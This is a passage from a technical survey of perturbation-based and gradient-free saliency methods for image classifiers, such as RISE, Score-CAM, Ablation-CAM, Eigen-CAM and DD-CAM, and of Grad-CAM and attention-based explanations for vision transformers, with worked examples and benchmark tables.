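and keeps the highest value. If one proposal has values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, its similarity is 0.36. Another with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.49, so that mask gets a weight of 0.49. The map is the sum of all the masks multiplied by their weights.

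The standard setting is 5,000 masks made from a 16 by 16 grid. One set of runs covers every detection in the image and takes about 70 seconds for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. A user can also supply a box for an object the detector missed. A 30 by 30 grid gives finer maps, but they are more speckled because a finer grid needs more masks.

The maps show that detectors use evidence outside the boxes they predict. In Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues' examples, the map for a pair of skis highlights the ski poles, and the map for a sink highlights the tap. When they replaced the detector's weights with random ones, the maps became unintelligible, so D-RISE passes that test.

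Novello and colleagues applied HSIC to a detector, using D-RISE's approach to scoring. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for D-RISE. Its insertion score was better (0.658 against 0.634), but its deletion score was worse (0.088 against 0.074).

### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, a method can search for one mask with a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class probability, and the preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep it. If m is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where the method hides it, the two searches minimise

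deletion: λ Σ_u (1 − m_u) + p^c(masked image)

preservation: λ Σ_u m_u − p^c(masked image)

where the sums run over all pixels u, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the region.

The deletion and preservation games can produce different masks. In the three-input example with a small λ, the deletion mask hides both x₁ and x₂, because hiding only one changes nothing. The preservation mask keeps just one of them, because one is enough, so someone who saw only that mask could wrongly conclude that the other had no influence. Both masks correctly treat x₃ as irrelevant.

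Trying every mask is impossible, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent to adjust a 28 by 28 mask over 300 steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Their method therefore needs gradients and can't explain a network that returns only its outputs. Saturation can still cause trouble, because a deletion search that starts with all three inputs visible has zero gradient. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a round mask in the centre of the image that already suppresses the score by 99%, which should help to avoid this.

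A search can also find masks that fool the network instead of removing evidence. In one photograph, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it created sharp artefacts in the sky instead of hiding the pole the network recognised. Fong and Vedaldi discourage such masks by penalising irregular shapes, enlarging the mask from a coarse grid and shifting the image slightly at each step. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these additions as key to visually compelling explanations. The masks therefore look clean partly because of these constraints rather than the network.

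Anyone can check the result of this approach by editing the picture. For a photograph of a truck, another method's heatmap highlighted the rear bumper, but covering the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering a box based on Fong and Vedaldi's mask lowered the probability substantially.

λ is hard to choose because it trades area against probability, which have no common unit. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) avoids this by fixing the area and searching for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score. It repeats the search for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, then chooses the smallest mask that reaches the score of the full photograph. Each search takes 1,600 steps, so all six take 9,600 forward and backward passes.

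No smaller region reaches the same score, provided that every search finds the best mask of its size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. The rest of the picture may have counted against "porcupine", or the search may have found a shape that happens to raise the score. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

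### Starting the search from a better place

A search can also work without gradients if it chooses among a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels. The usual greedy version starts with every region hidden and reveals the one that improves the score most, then the next best, until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, this requires 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. The search can miss regions that help only in combination, because it scores each addition separately.

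In July 2026, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, proposed two ways to start such a search. CoPAIR merges the regions into about 16 larger groups and tests the groups singly and in pairs. TRACE looks directly for a good set of a fixed size, usually 8 of the 64 regions. There are about 4.4 billion such sets, so it samples them in five rounds:

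1. Draw 32 random sets and run the network on each with everything else hidden.
2. Keep the seven sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions in those sets more likely in the next round.

After about 160 runs, TRACE returns the best set it has found. A user can treat this set as the explanation or start the greedy search from it. To start the search, TRACE ranks the regions in the set, keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the set's score and returns the others to the pool.

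The table shows results for ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly. CLIP RN101 is a convolutional version of CLIP.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, CLIP RN101 | Deletion, CLIP RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 | 0.434 | 0.116 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.704 | 0.075 |
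| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |

All the searches do much better than RISE and HSIC, in part because they optimise the score of partly revealed images, which is close to what insertion measures. Better starting points mostly improve insertion further but make deletion worse on both networks. This is probably because CoPAIR and TRACE select sets only by the score with their regions visible, without testing what happens when those regions are removed. Better starting points also save little time. On ResNet-101, the full search took about 4,100 runs without TRACE and 3,700 with it.

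The reduction in model runs is much larger when a user needs only one small set of regions. Gu and colleagues tested this on two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using cases where the model had wrongly answered whether an object was present. Showing the model only the regions that TRACE chose corrected 94.44% of 270 errors for Qwen and 96.00% of 300 for LLaVA, with about 165 runs per case. Full searches corrected 98.9% to 100%, but took roughly 1,500 to 4,200 runs. The test depends on knowing the right answer, so the method is more useful for diagnosing known errors than for correcting new ones.

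The chosen set may not be the only good explanation. Gu and colleagues compared an 8-region set with the first eight regions of a 10-region set for the same image, and on average 46% of the regions matched. Chance would give 12.5%, but the overlap is still low enough to suggest that quite different sets can score well.

### What replaces the hidden pixels

Every masking method has to replace what it hides with something, and this baseline can change the result. Black can't hide something that is already black, which is also a drawback in integrated gradients. If a network recognises penguins partly by black areas, a black patch could add evidence for "penguin". A constant colour also creates edges, and Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the visible part of an image is oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon.

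Blur avoids most sharp edges but may not remove enough information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions does little to fool a good classifier, which can fill in the details from the surroundings. They therefore use a constant colour for deletion, but start from a blurred image for insertion. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, blurring the flute in a photograph of a flute player does lower the network's confidence in "flute", although a person could still guess the instrument from the player's pose.

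These maps have the same weakness as deletion and insertion scores: the class score may drop because the masked image is unfamiliar to the network, not because evidence is missing. Occlusion with a 64-pixel square hides only about 8% of a photograph, while RISE hides half on average. Hiding more lets RISE detect causes that can substitute for each other, as in the three-input example, but it also makes the map depend on how the network behaves on images it would never normally receive.

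A generative model can fill the masked region with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* does this in an otherwise unchanged version of LIME. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that good results need very large models. The content can also be too realistic. If the generative model replaces a dog's hidden ear with another convincing ear, the classifier's score stays high and the ear seems unimportant.

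## Weighting feature maps without gradients

A network's feature maps can serve as masks for the input image, since each one marks the places where its channel responded. Several methods set the weights in CAM's sum of feature maps by masking the image this way, or by switching off part of the network, and measuring how the class score changes. Eigen-CAM also avoids gradients, but it doesn't use the class score.

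### Score-CAM: each channel as a mask

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the photograph by the result. If a channel is active on a dog's face, the masked photograph shows the face and is dark elsewhere. The network then scores it. If S_k is the class score under channel k's mask minus the score of a baseline image, the channel's weight is

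α_k^c = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

and the map is the usual weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Three channels with S_k of 5, 4 and 1 would get weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The baseline's score has no effect, because subtracting the same number from every S_k leaves the weights unchanged. The weights are also always positive, so Score-CAM cannot subtract evidence against the class.

Wang and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM's weights can give false confidence. In one photograph, three channels had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but masking the photograph with the channel that had the largest weight raised the class score least. The comparison is not quite fair, because a Grad-CAM weight is a slope, the effect of one more unit of activation, while the mask exposes a whole region of the image.

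Score-CAM can give a high weight to a channel the network doesn't use, because it scores the part of the image that the channel's mask uncovers. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' collars and the network makes no use of it. The mask uncovers the neck and some of the face, the face raises the score, and the collar channel gets a high weight. Sahar and colleagues warn that Score-CAM may emphasise strongly activated regions that are irrelevant to the class. Rescaling makes this worse, because a barely active channel produces as bright a mask as a strongly active one. Eshghi and colleagues describe a later version, ScoreCAM++, that passes the activations through a tanh function to separate high values from low ones more clearly.

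Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG-16. To measure average drop, they kept half of the pixels in each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To measure localisation, they calculated the share of the map's brightness inside the object's bounding box, using 500 photographs in which the object filled no more than half the image.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Brightness inside the box |
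|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 0.357 | 0.089 | 48.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 0.346 | 0.082 | 49.3% |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 0.386 | 0.077 | 63.7% |

Score-CAM also beat RISE, which had an average drop of 47.0% and placed 36.3% of its map's brightness inside the box. Score-CAM's large lead on average drop is partly due to the measure itself, which scores photographs masked by the map, much as Score-CAM does to choose its weights. Its other faithfulness gains are smaller, and they shrank further when *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the same network on 2,000 photographs. Score-CAM's insertion score was 0.542 against 0.536 for Grad-CAM, and its deletion score was 0.106 against 0.112. XGrad-CAM, which needs only one backward pass, scored 0.546 on insertion and 0.107 on deletion.

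The evidence on whether Score-CAM distinguishes classes is mixed. Wang and colleagues show a photograph in which VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" 0.2%, and Score-CAM highlighted the right animal for each. Li and colleagues show another, with "dog" at 97.12% and "cat" at 0.68%, in which the cat map was much less specific. They explain that masking may hardly change the score of a class when that score is already very low. This matters most if a program uses class probabilities in the formula instead of logits. If the probability of "cat" stays below 0.01 under every mask, the channels' weights can differ by at most about 1%, and the map is close to an unweighted sum of all the feature maps.

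### Ablation-CAM: switching channels off

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, tests the channel itself. It sets every activation in channel k to zero, runs the remaining layers and records the new class score, y_k^c. The weight is the relative drop:

w_k^c = (y^c − y_k^c) / y^c

In the earlier two-channel example, the class score is 8. Without channel 1 it falls to −4, a drop of 12, so the weight is 12/8 = 1.5. Without channel 2 it rises to 12, so the weight is −4/8 = −0.5. The weighted sum is [[6, −1], [−1, 6]], and the ReLU turns it into

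[[6, 0], [0, 6]]

The unused lower-right cell is still as bright as the upper-left one because Ablation-CAM spreads the drop of 12 over the channel's feature map, although the drop correctly measures only the effect of the channel as a whole. Ablation-CAM highlighted the animal in the blind zone for the same reason.

Dividing by y^c normally makes no difference to the final map, because it scales every weight by the same factor. But the logit of an improbable class can be negative, and dividing by it then reverses the sign of every weight. A program that follows the formula literally would highlight the evidence against such a class.

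In a supplement to the paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) compare the methods on ImageNet photographs, keeping the same number of pixels for every method. The table shows the average drop in confidence.

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% | 60.01% |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.19% | 81.32% | 79.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% | not tested |

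Ablation-CAM has a clear lead on the two networks with several fully connected layers and almost none on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM already divides the score exactly. The result for Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 is the opposite of what its inventors found. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the earlier success to larger highlighted areas. This may not fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues also fixed the number of pixels and still found Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead of Grad-CAM.

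### Channels that can replace each other

Removing one channel at a time fails in the earlier saturation example. Either of the dog's ears is enough for the full score, so both ears' channels get a weight of zero.

Li and colleagues point out that a layer often contains many similar channels, so when one is switched off, the others make up for it. Their method, FD-CAM, therefore switches off each channel together with the 5% of channels whose feature maps most resemble it, about 26 in a layer of 512. It also measures the effect of leaving only that group on, and averages the two effects. Grouping alone might not help with the ears, which activate different places and so have dissimilar feature maps. But leaving only one group on would help, since either ear alone gives a score of 1.

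FD-CAM then combines these weights with Grad-CAM's, so it still uses gradients. It did only slightly better than Ablation-CAM on insertion (0.553 against 0.550) and deletion (0.100 against 0.101).

Shapley values, which treat the channels as players, handle substitutes more systematically and give each ear channel 0.5. Calculating them exactly for 512 channels involves 2⁵¹² combinations, so practical methods approximate them. LIFT-CAM does this with DeepLIFT, which passes differences from reference activations back through the network (Eshghi et al.). LIFT-CAM had better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet photographs, but its weights depend on the chosen reference.

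Eshghi and colleagues describe ShapleyCAM as using gradients and second derivatives, so it belongs with the gradient methods, although Omae and Takahashi (2025) list it as gradient-free in a table in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*. Omae and Takahashi also found few applications of Shapley-based CAMs, and suggest that the amount of computation and the difficulty of implementation may be why.

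### Eigen-CAM: a map without a class

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the feature maps in a table with one row for each place and one column for each channel. Singular value decomposition then finds the combination of channels that captures the most activation. If v_k is channel k's entry in that combination, the map is

M_ij = Σ_k v_k A^k_ij

This is a weighted sum like CAM's, but its weights depend only on the activations. The activations are the same whichever class c the user picks, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical.

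In the two-channel example, the columns are (4, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 2, 0). The first is stronger and the two don't overlap, so Eigen-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 0. The map is [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. Reversing the sign of every slope would turn all the evidence for the class into evidence against it, but the map would stay the same. The second-strongest combination of channels can highlight another object, but the calculation doesn't connect either combination to a class.

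Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength. When VGG-16 labelled a photograph "dogsled" and ranked "collie" second, Eigen-CAM still highlighted the collie. Its maps also barely changed when adversarial noise changed the prediction. This is useful for finding the main object in a photograph, but it is a serious drawback for explaining an error, because the map looks the same whether the network is right or wrong.

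Eigen-CAM's original localisation results are hard to interpret. On ImageNet with VGG-16, its error was 47.67%, against 56.51% for Grad-CAM. But Bany Muhammad and Yeasin measured box overlap for Eigen-CAM on every photograph, and for the earlier methods only on photographs the network had classified correctly. If they counted the misclassified photographs as errors for the earlier methods, as is usual in this benchmark, those methods had an error of about 30% however accurate their boxes were, which could account for the whole difference.

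Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found much weaker localisation. Eigen-CAM's lift was 1.02 on their photographs, about the same as an evenly bright map, and 0.56 on brain scans. They also compared the maps before and after replacing the classifier's final weights with random ones. The rank correlation between the two maps was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM and 0.330 for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM's correlation had to be 1 because those weights come after the activations it uses.

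### ReciproCAM: masking places instead of channels

ReciproCAM, by Byun and Lee, drops the weighted sum. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023), the method keeps the activations of all channels at one cell of the grid, sets every other cell to zero, and runs the remaining layers. The resulting class score becomes that cell's value in the map. The method repeats this for every cell.

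In the two-channel example, the upper-left cell alone gives a score of 4 × 3 = 12, and the lower-left cell gives 2 × (−2) = −4. Each of the other two gives 0. The map is

[[12, 0], [−4, 0]]

This is the HiResCAM map, and the unused cell is dark. The two methods agree for any network with one fully connected layer and no constant term, provided ReciproCAM uses the class score rather than the probability. With a deeper head, ReciproCAM also highlights both ears when either one alone gives the full score. It fails when the score requires both ears, because neither cell alone produces one.

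Pham quotes results from ReciproCAM's inventors on ADCC, a combined score that rewards a low average drop, consistency and a compact map. ReciproCAM scored 81.38, Score-CAM 78.55 and Grad-CAM 76.4. Later tests don't show the same clear lead, and Pham's comparison table lists ReciproCAM's limitation as "not reproducible".

### Searching for weights or for a small set of channels

For each image, Opti-CAM uses gradient descent to search for the weights whose map, used as a mask on the image, gives the highest class score. It therefore still needs gradients, although it does not use a single slope as a weight. The method resembles Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but the mask must be one that a weighted sum of feature maps can form. Like Grad-CAM, Opti-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid.

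*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. It adapts delta debugging, a procedure programmers use to reduce a crashing input to the parts that cause the crash. DD-CAM splits the channels into two groups, sets one group to zero and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. If it does, the method discards that group and repeats the process on the remaining channels. If it can discard neither group, it tries smaller groups, down to single channels.

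Suppose there are eight channels and the prediction needs only channels 2 and 4. DD-CAM first discards channels 5 to 8 together, then channel 1, then channel 3, and stops after 11 tests. The remaining set is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one of its channels changes the prediction. A 1-minimal set is not always the smallest possible set. DD-CAM then weights each remaining channel by the drop in the class score when it is removed, scales the weights to add up to 1, and sums the weighted feature maps.

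In networks with average pooling and one linear layer, channels contribute to the scores independently. Khadka and colleagues therefore test each channel only once in these networks, and state that the result is still 1-minimal, but it isn't always. For example, if three channels contribute 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, the lead is 1. Removing either of the first two would reverse the prediction, so the method keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 4. Either of the first two could now be removed without changing the prediction, but the method doesn't test them again.

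The minimal set also limits what the map can show. If either ear is enough to preserve the prediction, DD-CAM keeps one and discards the other, depending on the order of the tests. It also leaves out channels that count against the class. Because DD-CAM tests whether the top prediction stays the same, it cannot make a map for the second-ranked class.

Khadka and colleagues compared methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows averages over three networks with average pooling (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3) and three VGG networks.

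| Method | Average drop, pooling networks | ADCC, pooling networks | Average drop, VGG | ADCC, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 13.9% | 0.809 | 16.1% | 0.787 |
| ReciproCAM | 15.1% | 0.765 | 17.4% | 0.775 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.3% | 0.801 | 19.1% | 0.744 |
| Score-CAM | 16.5% | 0.794 | 16.8% | 0.774 |
| Ablation-CAM | 19.2% | 0.780 | 24.1% | 0.751 |

DD-CAM leads narrowly in every column, but another result suggests some caution about small differences. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should produce the same map just before average pooling, and their ADCC scores on the pooling networks are equal. Yet masking the photograph with the map raised the network's confidence in 42.0% of cases for Grad-CAM and 37.4% for XGrad-CAM. DD-CAM's figure was 46.7%, so its lead over Grad-CAM is about the same size as this unexplained gap. Ablation-CAM also had a larger average drop than Grad-CAM on the VGG networks,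 the opposite of Desai and Ramaswamy's result.

The differences were much larger on 1,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists had boxed the abnormalities. DD-CAM's mean IoU was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for ReciproCAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. DD-CAM's highlighted regions covered 69% of the boxed area on average, but only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes.

### What the maps cost

The table shows how many runs each method needs after the first pass, for the last feature maps of two common networks. A partial run covers only the layers above those maps.

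| Method | VGG-16: 512 channels, 14 by 14 cells | ResNet-50: 2,048 channels, 7 by 7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial backward pass | 1 partial backward pass |
| Eigen-CAM | none, but one matrix decomposition | none, but one matrix decomposition |
| ReciproCAM | 196 partial runs | 49 partial runs |
| Ablation-CAM | 512 partial runs | 2,048 partial runs |
| Score-CAM | 512 full runs | 2,048 full runs |
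| DD-CAM | roughly 4,600 partial runs in favourable cases, 262,000 at worst | 2,048 partial runs |

DD-CAM needs a few more runs to weight the channels it keeps. Opti-CAM's compute depends on the number of optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Ablation-CAM's partial runs take almost no compute on ResNet-50, because the drop for each channel is its average activation times its weight in the final layer.

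Measurements of how much longer Score-CAM takes than Grad-CAM vary widely. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that it took 8.2 times as long on an EfficientNet, at 7.5 seconds against 0.92. Eigen-CAM took 4.4 times as long as Grad-CAM, but they note that a decomposition requiring less computation was available. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports average times of 3.378 seconds for Score-CAM and 0.023 for Grad-CAM, a ratio of about 147. Khadka and colleagues measured ratios of 69 on the pooling networks and 110 on VGG.

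Most of the disagreement probably comes from Grad-CAM's time, which was 40 times longer in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' test than in *Fusion-CAM*. This suggests that their test had a large fixed overhead, which makes the ratio look small. Score-CAM's ratio also stays well below the number of channels because a graphics processor can run many masked images at once.

Other methods reduce the number of runs by grouping channels or testing only some of them. Ablation-CAM++ switches off groups of channels, and Cluster-CAM clusters similar feature maps. gScoreCAM, a version of Score-CAM for CLIP, uses gradients to choose which channels to test. Group-CAM took 0.479 seconds in *Fusion-CAM*'s comparison, about a seventh of Score-CAM's time, and had the best deletion score in Li and colleagues' test.

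### When the extra runs are worth it

Gradient-free methods are most clearly useful for networks that can no longer compute gradients. Pham gives the example of networks converted for deployment in formats such as ONNX or OpenVINO. Score-CAM then requires access to the feature maps and the class score, while Ablation-CAM, ReciproCAM and DD-CAM also require a way to alter the feature maps and run the layers above them. None of these four methods works with an online service that returns only scores, so a user would need a method such as RISE.

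Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM can also differ when the network's output is saturated. Desai and Ramaswamy show PASCAL photographs that saturate VGG-16's output, including one of a horse and a person. Grad-CAM's map for one class also highlighted the other, while Ablation-CAM's was more specific. Setting a whole channel to zero is a large enough change to bring the output out of saturation, unless another channel can keep it there. However, these are selected examples, and taking the gradient of the score before softmax can avoid part of the problem without extra runs of the network.

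Some classifiers also contain parts that ordinary backpropagation cannot handle. Omae and Takahashi consider convolutional networks whose last layers have been replaced by principal component analysis and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that can do better with little training data. Grad-CAM doesn't apply directly to such a hybrid because the software can't compute all the gradients automatically, but they derived the missing ones by hand. They say that other CAM-type methods share this limitation. It doesn't seem to apply to Score-CAM, which needs only a number to compare across masked images and could use the support vector machine's decision value.

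The case for gradient-free methods would be stronger if a decision tree replaced the network's final layers. The tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and no method can derive informative weights from it. Switching off a channel can still move the tree's input across a threshold and change the prediction.

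## Vision transformers: tokens in place of feature maps

The CAM-type methods described so far start from a convolutional layer, whose cells stay roughly aligned with places in the photograph. A vision transformer (ViT), a design from 2020, has no such layer. It cuts the photograph into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token with information from all the others. Researchers still make Grad-CAM maps for these networks, but they must first choose a substitute for the feature maps.

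### Patches, attention and the class token

ViT-B/16, the usual example, divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A linear layer converts each patch into a token of 768 numbers, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. It also places a class token, which corresponds to no patch, at the start of the list. This token collects information from the other tokens, and the final classifier computes all the class scores from it alone.

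The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block begins with attention, in which token i receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here v_j is a linear function of token j, and the weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1. The network recomputes these weights for every image, based on how well token i matches token j. Twelve "heads" do this in parallel with different learned parameters, and the block combines their results. A small neural network then processes each token separately. After each of these two steps, the block adds the result to the token's previous value through a skip connection, as in a ResNet.

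*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) shows that the output of one attention step is a sum with one term per token. If every token described only its own patch, one could divide the output exactly among the patches. In an ordinary ViT, tokens no longer describe only their own patches after the first block. Suppose the token for a patch of grass puts 80% of its attention on the token for a dog's face. Its new value contains information about the dog, which the small network then mixes with information about the grass. In a map made from late tokens, a bright cell over the grass may represent evidence from the dog. The cells of a convolutional layer also draw on large areas, but those areas are at least centred on the cell.

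Jeanneret and colleagues avoid the problem by redesigning the network so that patch tokens never exchange information and only the class token collects it. The class score is then a sum of patch contributions, as in CAM, but the network loses some accuracy. Like CAM on a rebuilt VGG-16, this doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing ViT.

### Grad-CAM on a transformer, step by step

Grad-CAM treats each of the 768 positions in a token as a channel. The procedure is:

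1. Choose a block and a point inside it, run the image through the network, and compute the gradient of the class score at that point.
2. Drop the class token, which leaves 196 patch tokens.
3. Put the patch tokens back into their 14 by 14 grid, row by row. This gives 768 grids that can serve as feature maps.
4. Average the slopes, then weight and sum the maps as for a convolutional network.

The number of tokens to drop depends on the network. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a software tutorial, gives an example with 145 tokens, of which one is the class token and the other 144 form a 12 by 12 grid. DeiT, a ViT designed to need less training data, has a second token to drop in addition to the class token.

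In a standard ViT, using the output of the last block as the counterpart of the last convolutional layer gives a blank map. The classifier reads only the class token, and after the last attention step the patch tokens no longer pass anything to it. Changing a patch token anywhere after that step therefore has no effect on the score, so the gradients are all zero, and so are the weights computed from them. *CAM visualization*, a page in the documentation of the MMPretrain toolbox, warns users about this. The usual solution is to take the tokens just before the last attention step, where they can still influence the class token.

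Another way to avoid a blank map is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens. At the last block's output, however, the resulting map does not explain the score, because it shows values that had no effect on it. Cheng (2025) notes that the classifier never uses these final patch tokens, so they are left untrained.

### What 175 papers meant by "Grad-CAM"

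In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers handle these choices. They searched Google Scholar for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those from the NeurIPS conference, the journal IEEE Access and an open archive of computer vision conferences. They checked the remaining 550 or so papers by hand and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

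Wall and colleagues identify six places in a block where one could take the "feature maps":

- the tokens before attention
- the attention weights themselves
- the output of each head
- the tokens before the small network
- the small network's output
- the block's final output

The channel weights can come from the patch tokens' average gradient or from the class token's gradient. Across 12 blocks, these options give well over 100 maps for one image and class. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block.

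The table shows what the 175 papers cited for their method.

| Source cited for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Their own adaptation to transformers, or an earlier one that they said they used | 26 |
| Work on transformers, without saying whether they used its method | 18 |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

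Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own method and 13 relied on one of those descriptions. Wall and colleagues flag at least eight of the 13 descriptions as unclear about some step, such as where the activations came from or how the method combined the heads. Citing the library doesn't specify the layer either, since users choose it themselves.

In 135 of the papers, the maps were only illustrations. The missing details matter more in the 23 papers that used the maps as part of a larger method and the 17 that used them for measurements, because a different choice could change the results there. The audit covers a limited set of publications and doesn't measure how many of the published maps were misleading. But a reader who sees only "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can't tell which of more than 100 maps the authors chose, or whether they chose it because it looked good.

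### Why attention is not importance

The class token's row of attention weights has one number for each patch, so it already looks like a map. Each weight measures how much information the class token takes from a patch, but not how that information affects the score. For example, the score for "dog" might be the sum, over three patches, of the attention weight times the effect of the patch's information.

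| | Sky | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Effect on the dog score per unit of attention | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Contribution to the dog score | 0 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The attention map is brightest over the sky, which contributes nothing. The map would also be the same for the class "cat", because the network computes the attention weights without reference to any class.

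Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, corrects for the mixing in earlier blocks but not for this problem. It averages the heads in each block and accumulates the attention from block to block:

R_l = ½ (A_l + I) R_{l−1}, with R_0 = I

Here A_l is the table of attention weights in block l, and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. The map is the class token's row of the final table. Suppose a network has two blocks. In the first, the grass token puts all its attention on the dog token, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token puts all its attention on the grass token. The second block's attention map gives grass 1 and the dog 0. Rollout gives each of them 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the class token.

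Rollout therefore shows that information from the dog arrived through the grass token. But it assumes that the skip connection always carries half the information, and it ignores the small networks. It also ignores the effect on the class score, so its maps for two classes in the same image are identical. *SkipPLUS* (2024) points out that the same accumulation works with other measures of influence between tokens, and the resulting maps can differ between classes.

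### Adding the class through relevance and gradients

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf proposed such a measure in 2021. Their method first gives every attention weight a share of the class score through relevance propagation, the procedure behind Relevance-CAM. It multiplies each share by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. This gives one table per block:

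Ā_l = I + mean over heads of ( ∇A_l ⊙ R_l )⁺

In this formula, R_l contains the relevance shares, ∇A_l contains the gradients, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The method multiplies the tables from all the blocks together and takes the class token's row. The gradients make the map depend on the class, and multiplying the tables tracks information through the blocks, as in rollout.

Chefer and colleagues later replaced the relevance shares with the attention weights, so the method no longer needs special propagation rules. Eshghi and colleagues list this version as suitable for networks that combine images with text. In the three-patch example, multiplying attention by gradient gives contributions of 0, 1.2 and −0.3, and setting negative values to zero removes the cat's contribution of −0.3.

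LeGrad, by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), uses the gradient alone and sums it over the blocks. The supplement to *LeGrad* (2025) justifies this with the usual linear approximation. In the example, the dog gets 4 rather than 1.2. It would still get 4 if the class token had put only 0.001 of its attention there, so the map shows where more attention would raise the class score rather than what produced the score.

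### BiCAM: keeping the evidence against a class

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative values. For each patch, their method, BiCAM, computes

M_i = Σ_l Σ_h a_i (v_i · g)

where a_i is the class token's attention to patch i in head h of block l, v_i is the patch's information in that head, and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives there. With no ReLU, the example's map is 0, 1.2 and −0.3, which adds up to the score of 0.9. In a real network the values are only local estimates, and Su and Luo caution that a negative value doesn't show what would happen if the patch were absent. In one of their photographs, the map for "tusker" is positive on an elephant and negative on a zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses this.

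Su and Luo tested faithfulness on ViT-B/16 by blacking out the image's 196 patches one at a time, once from least to most important and once in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve from the first run minus the area under the curve from the second. AGCAM, in the table below, is another method that combines attention with gradients.

| Method | Faithfulness, ImageNet | IoU, ImageNet | IoU, PASCAL |
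|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.069 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.340 | 0.203 | 0.168 |
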